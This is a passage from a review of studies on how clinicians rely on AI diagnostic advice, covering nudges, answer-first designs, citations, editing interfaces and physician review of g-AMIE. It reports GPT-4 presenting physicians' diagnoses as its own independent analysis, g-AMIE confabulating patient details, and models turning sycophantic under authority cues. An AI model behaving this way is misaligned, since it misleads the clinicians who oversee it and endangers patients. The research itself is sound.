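A clinician who reads advice before forming a view has no independent answer to compare it with. Xu and colleagues tested this by varying the order. Participants either gave a diagnosis and then saw the AI's prediction, or saw the prediction first, answered, and then reconsidered with the prediction hidden. When physicians saw a language model's explanation first, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher than when they answered first.

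The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this result as the weak point in physicians' resistance, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points is three or four people. They found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders (p = 0.57). Order was also not the only thing that differed, because only participants who answered first could see the AI's prediction when they made their final decision.

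An explanation can make a wrong answer more harmful. The clearest evidence comes from Xu's lay participants, some of whom saw a wrong prediction alone while others saw one with a written explanation. After adjustment, the explanation increased the loss of accuracy by about five points (p = 0.035). In one case the AI had mistaken a harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model then described the mole's shape, color and border in the terms doctors use for melanoma. Xu and colleagues suggest that a reader who looks back at the photograph with that description in mind may see the signs it lists, but they did not test this. They did not find the same added harm among physicians. Teng's trial cannot isolate the effect of explanations, because no group received a wrong answer without one.

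Fluent writing may also make wrong advice more credible. This is a common explanation for the risks of language models, but *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the studies it identified had not tested it directly. Teng's results show that some explanations misled far more students than others did. On the most persuasive questions, 82% of students chose the promoted wrong option, compared with 18% of those without explanations. On the less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%. The difference could be due to the wording, the medical argument or the appeal of the wrong option. A direct test would give clinicians the same wrong diagnosis and the same reasons in polished and in clumsy prose.

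The effort of checking probably matters too. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an automated system when its output is harder to verify. A clinician can check a dose in a minute, but checking an explanation of why a patient's symptoms fit a rare disease may require working through the whole case again.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant errors choose which cases contain them, whereas an AI's own errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where clinicians also struggle. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 137 Chinese general practice trainees on mistakes that GPT-4o had made on its own. The study was a survey, not a randomized trial, but it helps show what trials with planted errors may miss.

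GPT-4o answered 386 questions from a Chinese medical examination, and experts found a wrong answer or a faulty explanation in 87 of its responses (22.5%). It did worst on the questions that demanded the most clinical judgment, getting only 30.4% of them right. The trainees were also least accurate at judging its responses to those questions. Errors planted across cases of ordinary difficulty would not reproduce this overlap between the model's weaknesses and the trainees', so trials that use them may overestimate how well clinicians catch mistakes. But researchers can also make planted errors unusually convincing. Teng and colleagues used explanations that were either wholly right or wholly wrong, and acknowledged that this may overstate the effect of more mixed advice.

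The trainees saw equal numbers of sound and faulty responses, and typically accepted 86% of the sound ones and 74% of the faulty ones. At GPT-4o's natural error rate, 225 of every 1,000 responses would be faulty. The trainees would decline to accept about 59 of those and about 109 of the 775 sound ones, so nearly two-thirds of the responses they declined would be correct. This is not quite the spoiling rate defined earlier, because a trainee who doubts a correct answer may look it up and keep it. It still shows that more suspicion is not enough if clinicians cannot tell good advice from bad.

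### Error rates and sample sizes

Wrong advice was far more common in these studies than it should be in any system a hospital would choose to use.

| Study | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 50% in the flawed group | Inserted by researchers |
| Teng and colleagues | 111 students | 100% in the misleading group | Written to mislead |
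| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | About 21% | The image model's own mistakes |
| Zhou and colleagues | 137 trainees | 50% | GPT-4o's own mistakes |

The overall harm from wrong advice depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how much each error lowers accuracy. Suppose wrong advice lowers accuracy by 29 points compared with sound advice, which is the rough estimate for Qazi's flawed vignettes. A model that is wrong in half of all cases would then reduce average accuracy by about 14 points, and one that is wrong in 5% of cases would reduce it by about 1.4. Xu's lay participants lost more accuracy from each wrong explanation than they gained from each right one, but their overall accuracy still rose by 7.7 points because the AI was right on ten of the 12 images. At those rates of gain and loss, the explanations would have done net harm only if the AI had been right less than about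 61% of the time.

Scaling the results down in this way could understate the harm, however, because each error could do more damage in a clinic than in Qazi's trial. People tend to be less watchful when errors are rare, and the three bad recommendations in the trial's six cases may have made participants suspicious.

The samples are also small. Qazi and colleagues planned for 25 physicians in each group but enrolled 22. Their confidence interval excludes zero by a wide margin, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But six vignettes cover very little of medicine, and one especially convincing error could account for much of the result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 radiologists and 2,020 assessments, which its authors still call a proof of concept.

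Most of these trials used written vignettes or photographs, which give every participant the same information, whereas in a consultation the doctor decides what to ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken suggestions given to physicians while they were still questioning the patient, and also reported a sign of overreliance. A wrong suggestion at that stage could keep the doctor from asking the question that would have exposed the mistake, a harm that vignettes cannot capture.

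## Trials of ways to make clinicians check more carefully

Twenty hours of AI training had not protected the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice, and the same research group then tested a change to the screen. Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted the results in June 2026 as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes, each with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, and put deliberate, clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a nudge, a cue that steers people's decisions without restricting their options.

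### A benchmark score and a traffic light

The nudge had two parts, according to the copy of the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva. When a physician opened the panel with the recommendation, the top of the panel showed how accurately ChatGPT diagnoses cases in standard medical datasets. This figure was meant to remind physicians, before they relied on the advice, that the model can be wrong.

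The second part was specific to the case. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the physician saw the mean as a number with a colored light. The light was red if the mean was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. The usual safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

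Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the answers much as in the earlier trial. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the 14-point gap in scores between flawed and sound advice in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and participants.

A nudge that only made physicians distrust the AI would raise scores on cases where its recommendation was flawed and lower them where it was sound. In their abstract, Qazi and colleagues report only the average gain over all six vignettes, about 7.6 points. Since half the recommendations were flawed, the changes for flawed and sound recommendations must average to that figure, but very different pairs of changes could produce it. The table shows three hypothetical pairs and what each would mean if the AI were wrong in only 5% of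 cases.

| Change on flawed cases | Change on sound cases | Average change, 50% of advice wrong | Average change, 5% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.0 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −3.6 |

In the last row, physicians do better in the trial but would do worse in a clinic, where most of the advice they had learned to distrust would be sound. The first row is also possible, because a high rating could encourage physicians to use good advice they would otherwise have ignored. The registration lists the nudge's effect at each confidence level as a secondary outcome, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

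Physicians in the nudge group saw both parts, so either could account for the gain. The light also did more than remind physicians to be careful, because it gave them assessments from two models that had not written the advice. The models' assessments may have been unusually useful in this trial because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, so GPT-5.1 could flag a claim that it would not have made. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is probably less likely to flag it, and the other two models may make the same mistake.

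### Trust calibration and the need for a signal

The light was meant to improve trust calibration, which means checking advice more carefully when it is more likely to be wrong. In trials of diagnostic advice, a correction is a clinician's right answer after a wrong recommendation, and spoiling is a wrong answer after a correct one. General suspicion tends to raise both rates, while good calibration raises only the correction rate.

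Clinicians who trust AI too little can also miss chances to correct their own errors. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%). Those 139 corrections were partly offset by the 82 correct answers they abandoned for the AI's wrong ones, so their accuracy barely improved.

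Trust in AI advice often depends more on the clinician than on the advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found that clinicians' existing attitudes toward AI guided their acceptance of its recommendations in 10 of 11 studies. Clinicians cannot use their general opinion of AI to choose which drafts to check, because it is the same for every draft. They need a signal that differs between good and bad advice.

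Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error. A clinician has time to check 135 drafts closely and corrects 60% of the errors in those, but only 20% of the errors in the rest. If a warning light marks 80% of the erroneous drafts and 10% of the sound ones, it marks 40 erroneous drafts and 95 sound ones, 135 in all. The clinician checks these closely and corrects 26 of the 50 errors, or 52% (24 in the marked drafts and two in the others). If the light marked 135 drafts at random, the clinician would correct about 13 errors, or 25%.

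Warning lights also give a higher proportion of false alarms as errors become rarer. In a trial where half the advice is wrong, 89% of this light's warnings would be justified. That would fall to 30% if 5% of drafts had errors, and to about 7% if 1% did. Clinicians who keep finding nothing wrong after a warning may stop looking, much as people searching for rare targets quit early. A nudge that works on six vignettes could therefore lose its effect after a few months of use.

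The model's own confidence would be the most convenient signal of which answers to check, but it can fail when clinicians most need it. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* tested models on dental and facial imaging cases that included misleading context. When the misleading information seemed to come from an authority, the models' average stated confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, so displaying it would not have helped a clinician choose which answers to check. Partly for this reason, the nudge trial averaged the ratings of three models. Another possible signal is disagreement among one model's repeated answers.

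The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* identified 11 studies in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Influences on trust included confidence signals, relevant explanations and feedback on how the system had performed. Three of the 11 still linked clinicians' reliance to overreliance or a related bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short.

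### Who gives the first assessment

Asking clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, and it can be done without knowing which advice is wrong. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this approach with showing clinicians the AI's answer first. They recruited 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, between December 2024 and January 2025. Each had an hour to complete up to six vignettes based on real patients.

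The researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. Twenty-seven physicians entered the case, read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps, and wrote their own answers. The other 43 first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers. The AI could also produce a synthesis that showed where it and the physician agreed or disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. Physicians who had answered first normally saw this synthesis automatically, while the others could ask for it.

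Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored an average of 85%, and those who gave their own assessment first finished with 82%. The 3.0-point difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points. The baseline score with conventional resources was 75%, based on the initial answers of the 43 physicians who gave their own assessment first, so some of their later improvement could reflect a second look at the case. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group.

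On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who committed to an answer first. They may still have anchored on the AI's answers, which were good enough that a physician who stayed close to them would usually score well. The researchers did not plant errors or report separate scores for cases in which the AI was wrong, so the trial provides neither a correction rate nor a spoiling rate.

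It does show how often a second opinion helped or harmed the physicians who had answered first. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, mostly by one point out of four. Answering first also took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

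The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers. Everett and colleagues had told it to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, they checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had not. The AI's agreement was therefore weak evidence that the physician was right. This is an example of content steering, in which a model takes a clinician's diagnoses or plans into its answer and presents them as its own analysis. A system could prevent this by producing the AI's analysis before giving the model the physician's answers.

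Other evidence on having clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice is mixed. Xu found less apparent deference but no difference in final accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Committing first may make clinicians less likely to be misled by wrong advice, but also less likely to benefit from correct advice.

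Clinicians who give an initial answer before seeing the AI's output may not examine the case again afterward. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents assessed mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than their own judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, which the researchers warn may be passive reassurance.

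### Explanations and how clinicians use them

Explaining AI advice could help clinicians find errors in it, or could make wrong advice more persuasive. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different formats. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in the advice.

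Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Some of this gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning still did better after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but they had no significant advantage when the researchers considered only cases in which all formats were equally right or wrong.

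The share of radiologists who followed the advice gives a better idea of how each format affected checking.

| Format of the advice | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | Followed a correct diagnosis with a correct explanation | Followed a correct diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 30.6% | 90.1% | 81.2% |
| List of five | 80.0% | 87.7% | 75.0% |
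| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 90.8% | 94.0% |

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether advice is correct. That fits the comparison with the list of five, but radiologists rejected wrong advice about equally often when they saw a single diagnosis, so step-by-step reasoning probably did little for the correction rate compared with that format. It may have lowered the spoiling rate, since radiologists were less likely to reject a correct diagnosis because of a faulty explanation. The reasoning was also longer, averaging 189 words compared with 63.

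These percentages are only a rough guide to the correction rate, because a radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis can still give another wrong one. They are also based on few errors. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong in four with step-by-step reasoning, five with a single diagnosis and seven with the list, and those cases may have differed in difficulty.

The result for the list is surprising because physicians use differential diagnosis, in which they consider several possible causes, to avoid settling on one too early. The researchers suggest that a list of five can seem complete, which makes people less likely to think of a diagnosis it omits. Clinicians who are given a list can choose from it without having to search for possibilities, as they would when writing their own.

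*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized vignette study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

### Source passages

Passages from guidelines or textbooks seem more useful for checking than a model's own reasoning, because the clinician can compare the answer with text the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Their system, CORA, answered multiple-choice questions using passages it found in a collection of guidelines and a textbook.

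Each physician answered 16 questions. They first gave their own answer, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. Before giving a final answer, they had to say whether each passage supported CORA's choice, whether or not they thought it was correct. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Both the benefits and the harm depended on whether the citations seemed to support the answer. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if at least one passage seemed supportive, but in only 17 of 50 (34.0%) if none did. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and in two of 25 if none did. Chanda and colleagues point out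 that a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to establish the answer.

The citations were a weak indication of whether an answer was correct. Three physicians had rated the cited passages for 192 of the questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of those where they did not. These figures imply that it got about 24 questions wrong, and that about 11 of its wrong answers seemed to have support. A clinician who relied on missing support as a warning would therefore have had no warning of nearly half the errors.

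Some of these effects may have other causes, because the researchers did not randomize how supportive the passages were. A question that produced a convincing but irrelevant passage may also have had a more tempting wrong answer. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether citations raised or lowered the correction rate, or how much physicians would have improved by simply reconsidering. Physicians also had to rate every passage before they could continue, which is more checking than most software requires.

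Chanda and colleagues propose testing systems that indicate whether a source proves an answer or only matches its subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before clinicians revise their own answers. Such a check would target errors like the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a correct answer because of misleading support, but it could also make clinicians slower to accept good advice.

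### Highlighting doubtful statements

Highlighting suits notes and replies better than diagnoses, because it can direct a reader to one suspicious sentence in a long draft. Software would compare each statement with the patient's record and mark those the record does not support. It could need to mark only a small part of the text. *Reverse Probing* (2026), which presents a method for finding such statements, uses 100 discharge summaries written by a language model. Medical experts had marked an average of 1.14 unsupported passages per summary, or about 2% of the text.

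Clinicians do not always agree on which statements to flag. In *VeriFact* (2025), groups of three clinicians compared statements from hospital summaries with patients' records. They agreed on 88.5% of the individual claims that a language model had written and on 84.7% of its full sentences. Most disagreements involved statements that at least one clinician considered unsupported or not addressed in the record. The distinction matters to a reviewer because a drug that contradicts the medication list is probably an error, while a symptom missing from the record may be something the patient mentioned during the visit.

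These studies measure how accurate the marks are, but they don't show how highlighting affects the correction rate, the spoiling rate or review time. Good marks could shorten review by narrowing the search to a sentence or two. But they could also make clinicians read the unmarked text less carefully, much as prescribers missed errors when their software gave no warning. False marks could raise the spoiling rate if clinicians delete correct statements to be safe. A trial could measure all three effects by giving clinicians the same drafts with accurate marks, inaccurate marks or none.

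Highlighting also does little about omissions, because missing advice leaves no sentence to mark. Software would have to show it separately.

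## Studies of interfaces for editing and approving AI drafts

Software can offer clinicians two ways to correct an error they find in an AI draft. In direct editing, the clinician changes the text by hand. In instructed editing, the clinician tells the model what to change and the model rewrites the draft. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with writing an answer from scratch.

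### Nine eye surgeons and 144 questions

The study took place in June and July 2025 at the Jaipur and Hyderabad branches of Sankara Eye Hospital in India. Nine ophthalmologists, who each performed at least ten cataract operations a week, answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The researchers took the questions from a chatbot that patients in India had used.

For a third of their questions, the doctors typed an answer into an empty box. For another third, they received a draft from GPT-4o and could edit it directly. For the rest, they also received a draft but could change it only by writing instructions in a separate box. The model then produced a new version with additions in green and deletions struck through in red, and the doctors could return to earlier versions. Three doctors answered each question, one by each method, which produced 432 answers in all.

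Other doctors in the study then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without knowing which method had produced them. Both kinds of editing did significantly better than writing from scratch on all three measures. Raters judged 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch harmful, compared with seven of those edited directly and five of those edited by instruction. Instructed editing was rated slightly but statistically significantly better than direct editing on harm, but the two did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.07) or completeness (p = 0.7).

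Handwritten answers averaged 90 characters, or roughly 15 words, compared with 335 characters for drafts edited directly and 352 for drafts edited by instruction. Very short answers can leave out important advice. Sharma and colleagues cite an inaccurate and harmful answer that told a patient only that complete bed rest was not recommended and that they could resume their daily activities. The paper does not say which method produced it, but a longer answer would have had room to list the activities to avoid. The difference in length may also have undermined the blinding, because the raters had spent two sessions working with long drafts and would probably have recognized answers that began as drafts.

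The raters did not score the original drafts, so the study does not measure how much the doctors' review improved them. In direct editing, the doctors left 110 of the 144 drafts unchanged, so the ratings for that method mostly reflect GPT-4o's own text. Because the researchers did not plant errors, the study also has no correction rate to compare with the one-third in Biro's simulation.

### What the doctors changed

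The doctors edited 34 drafts directly (23.6%) and 51 by instructing the AI to change them (35.4%). Across both methods, Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content (only about a fifth of all changes), and nine changes of wording or structure. The doctors mostly wanted shorter answers, and they almost always removed closing advice to consult a doctor.

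One patient question was whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during cataract surgery. The AI draft began by incorrectly saying that they do not. One doctor, who was editing the text directly, replaced this with a statement that surgeons use needles in a standard way for some steps. Another doctor, who was revising the draft by giving the model instructions, told it to remove the first sentence. Both changes removed the false statement, but only the first answered the patient's question. A reviewer can thus turn a false statement into an omission, and the two edits would score the same on a count of remaining false statements.

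Another draft told patients to fast for six hours before surgery. That advice suits general anesthesia, but surgeons usually use local anesthesia for cataract operations, and one doctor explained that two hours is enough. Many other changes adapted the text to India, which the prompt had not mentioned. For example, the doctors converted dollars to rupees and replaced the named surgical technique with one more common in India.

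Clinicians also left some advice unchanged when they disagreed with it. One draft advised waiting a week before a head bath (a bath that includes washing the hair), but the surgeon who reviewed it would have said two weeks. He left the advice alone because it was "not completely wrong", and said he had edited only where he strongly disagreed. He had noticed the discrepancy, whereas the physicians in Biro's study may have overlooked the errors they let through.

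His decision is debatable. If one week is as safe as two, he avoided a pointless edit, and patients might benefit from hearing the same advice from everyone at the hospital. Another surgeon in the study favored such standardization. But if the extra week prevents complications, the patient received worse advice than the surgeon would have given without the AI. Repeatedly approving the same draft could also lead him to accept its timeline in his own practice. One participant said the AI's answers "can manipulate our thinking", although a study of two sessions cannot show whether that happens.

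### Where the time went

On average, the doctors took 52.0 seconds to write an answer, 27.9 seconds to handle a draft by direct editing and 46.4 seconds to handle one by instructed editing. The two averages for drafts include those that the doctors approved unchanged.

Sharma and colleagues also report the average time for edited drafts separately, so the average for unedited drafts can be calculated. The 144 drafts in direct editing took about 4,018 seconds in total (144 × 27.9), of which the 34 edited drafts took about 1,707 (34 × 50.2). This leaves 2,311 seconds for the 110 unedited drafts, or about 21 seconds each. The same calculation gives about 25 seconds for each unedited draft in instructed editing.

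| | Writing | Direct editing | Instructed editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Share of drafts edited | n/a | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Average time per edited draft | n/a | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Average time per unedited draft (calculated) | n/a | 21 s | 25 s |

Direct editing saved about 3,470 seconds over the 144 questions compared with writing the answers. About 98% of the saving came from drafts that the doctors left unchanged. The drafts they edited took nearly as long as writing an answer and accounted for only about 60 seconds of the saving.

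With instructed editing, the doctors saved about 2,500 seconds on the 93 drafts they left alone but lost about 1,700 on the 51 they changed, for a net saving of about 800. The balance depends on f, the share of drafts edited:

average time = 25(1 − f) + 85.3f

This equals the 52 seconds needed for writing when f is about 45%. If the doctors had wanted to change more drafts than that, instructed editing would have been slower than writing without a draft. Direct editing had no break-even point, because even an edited draft took no longer than writing. More editing would still have reduced its advantage: if the doctors had changed twice as many drafts, its average time would have risen from 28 to about 35 seconds.

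Measures that make clinicians correct more drafts will therefore use up some of the time that drafts save. The 21 seconds for an unedited draft also leave little time to check it. These drafts averaged about 357 characters, or some 60 words, so a doctor could read the question and the answer once at a normal pace. That may be enough for an experienced surgeon answering a general question about cataracts, but for the woman on a blood thinner who asks about ibuprofen, the clinician would also have to open her medication list.

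Comparing edited drafts with the average handwritten answer may make editing look slower than it is. The doctors probably changed more drafts on difficult questions, which would also have taken longer than 52 seconds to answer from scratch. Times varied widely from one answer to the next. The doctors had practiced the methods in only one training session of about an hour, so some of the extra time for instructed editing may disappear with experience. Software in a clinic also adds steps that this study left out, so the times are a poor guide to how much time doctors would save in practice.

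### Direct and instructed editing compared

Although instructed editing was slower than direct editing, the doctors rated it the least demanding method, both mentally and physically. One surgeon explained that when he added a sentence by hand, he had to find the right place for it and match the style of the draft. When he gave an instruction, the model did both. Nine of the directly edited answers, by six doctors, contained informal phrasing or mistakes in grammar or punctuation. The researchers found none of these in the answers edited by instruction.

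Instructed editing can also make corrections more consistent. Drafts often repeated a point in different words, so a doctor who corrected one sentence had to find and correct the others. One surgeon said the model removed such inconsistencies automatically. This matters for safety because a patient who reads both the original and corrected advice cannot tell which to follow.

Larger changes were harder to make by instruction. The doctors needed 134 instructions for the 51 drafts they changed, an average of 2.6 per draft, and two drafts took seven each. In direct editing, doctors who disagreed with a whole draft usually deleted it and wrote their own. In instructed editing, they could ask for a new draft, but some ended up typing the entire answer as an instruction.

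The researchers found five cases in which the model did not carry out an instruction as the doctor intended. When one doctor asked it to remove the third sentence, it removed the second. When asked to delete everything "from eating onwards", it also deleted two other sentences, and when asked to remove the second and fourth sentences, it removed only the second. The doctors corrected these errors by going back to an earlier version, typing "undo" or repeating the instruction more precisely.

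Five failures in 134 instructions is about 4%, and newer models may do better. But each failure could delete a correct warning or leave a dangerous sentence in place, so the clinician has to review the draft again after every instruction. The colored markings made this easier by showing what had changed, but they cannot help if the instruction is wrong and the model follows it correctly.

Three doctors completed one session on their phones, despite instructions to use a computer. All three preferred instructed editing on the phone because placing a cursor and deleting long passages is awkward on a small screen. One said he rarely sits at a computer and would probably answer patients on his phone in practice. Clinics choosing between the two methods may therefore need to consider the device as well as the doctor.

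Sharma and colleagues suggest letting clinicians switch between methods, with direct editing for small changes and a clear undo button for instructions. They also propose two-sentence drafts by default, which clinicians could expand. Shorter drafts would take less time to read and trim, but they could leave out a needed warning. Brevity may have been one reason the handwritten answers were rated harmful more often.

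The nine doctors were a convenience sample from one hospital group, and patients did not rate the answers. The difference between seven and five harmful answers is too small to show that instructed editing is safer, even though its average harm ratings were better.

### An AI interview followed by a physician's review

The eye surgeons reviewed answers to patients' written questions. In a more ambitious arrangement, the AI interviews the patient, and a clinician later reviews and releases the medical advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, call this asynchronous oversight because the physician need not be present during the conversation. They contrast it with Mo, a chat service from the telehealth platform Alan, in which a general practitioner must rate every AI reply within 15 minutes.

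The study, from Google, tested a system called g-AMIE. It is a restricted version of AMIE, the company's research system for diagnostic conversations, and runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced with stronger ones. The interview has three phases:

1. The system asks about the patient's symptoms, medical history, drugs and family until it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses.
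2. It asks further questions to decide between those diagnoses.
3. It summarizes what it has recorded, invites corrections and questions, and tells the patient that a physician will review the conversation.

g-AMIE is not allowed to give individualized medical advice during the interview, which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A separate component checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the message up to three times. After the interview, the system drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient that explains the likely diagnosis and the next steps.

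In one scenario, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with a burning pain in her stomach. Near the end of the interview, she mentioned that she had vomited twice and that the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a possible sign of internal bleeding. g-AMIE replied that this could be significant. When she asked about further tests and whether she might have cancer, it declined to answer and said that instructions would follow by email after a doctor's review. A real patient with these symptoms could be in danger if the review took too long.

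### The clinician cockpit

Physicians in the study reviewed cases on a screen that Google calls the clinician cockpit. When the designers asked ten outpatient physicians what they would need to take over a case, all ten wanted the information as a SOAP note, a standard format whose four parts are the patient's account (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the diagnosis and reasoning (assessment), and the proposed tests and treatment (plan).

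A short summary of the patient's main complaint runs across the top of the screen. The full transcript of the interview is on the left, the SOAP note is in the middle, and the drafted message is on the right. Below the message, the physician chooses either to send it or to request a follow-up consultation, in which case the system supplies a standard message. The physician can edit every part of the note and the drafted message, but not the transcript.

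With the transcript beside the note, the physician can check each recorded symptom against what the patient said. Vedadi and colleagues found a draft that left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore treated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A physician could catch this error by reading the transcript.

The transcript is less helpful when the AI did not ask a relevant question. Each scenario listed ten "red flag" questions that could reveal or rule out important conditions, and g-AMIE covered 64.2% of them on average. Human clinicians under the same restrictions covered fewer, and the researchers note that even a good clinician would not ask all ten. But a physician who notices a missing question can get the answer only through a follow-up consultation, so approving the draft is quicker.

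### What the physicians' edits achieved

Vedadi and colleagues tested g-AMIE on 60 scenarios with patient actors. Each actor also had text conversations with an early-career primary care physician and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. These clinicians had to withhold medical advice and write a SOAP note and a message. Twenty primary care physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had conducted the interview. The researchers asked them to act as though responsible for the outcome.

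The reviewing physicians accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3%). They accepted the same share of messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 80% from the early-career physicians. Acceptance is weak evidence of quality, since Biro's physicians also sent most of the drafts that contained errors. But in the g-AMIE study, unlike Sharma's, independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing.

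In the g-AMIE scenarios, edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in four of 60 cases (6.7%), worsened it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43 (71.7%). Edits to human clinicians' notes improved the diagnosis more often, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 16.7% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

A result like this is to be expected when drafts are good. In an automated comparison with the scenarios' correct answers, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians, so the reviewers had fewer wrong diagnoses to correct in g-AMIE's notes and more right ones that they could make wrong. Chance may also have contributed, because notes with unusually high first ratings tend to score lower when rated again, even if nobody has made them worse.

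Some of the decline may also reflect different preferences between reviewers and raters about how much detail a note should include. g-AMIE's notes were long, and reviewers often shortened them by removing the reasons for each diagnosis. A rater could consider the shorter version less adequate even though the patient would receive the same care. Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the appropriateness of diagnoses or management plans after editing.

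Reviewers also made edits for purposes that a diagnosis score does not measure. They added advice to seek more urgent care and, according to the researchers, consistently corrected confabulations, meaning details that the patient had not given. Editing improved the recommendations for follow-up but generally worsened the recommendations for tests, on which g-AMIE was already strong. The independent raters concluded that reviewers had not edited the message appropriately in 43.3% of the scenarios.

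The study provides evidence that reviewers sometimes made drafts worse and sometimes missed improvements. It doesn't give an exact rate for either, because only one version of each case was reviewed and the raters sometimes disagreed with the reviewers about what good care required. Vedadi and colleagues also note that the reviewers had no special training and did not know which tests or services would be available to the patient.

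### How much physician time it saved

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less time than primary care physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The two groups worked at different times and on different sets of cases, and the researchers chose somewhat harder conditions for the new study, which could have slowed review. A randomized comparison would be needed to separate the effect of the workflow from such differences.

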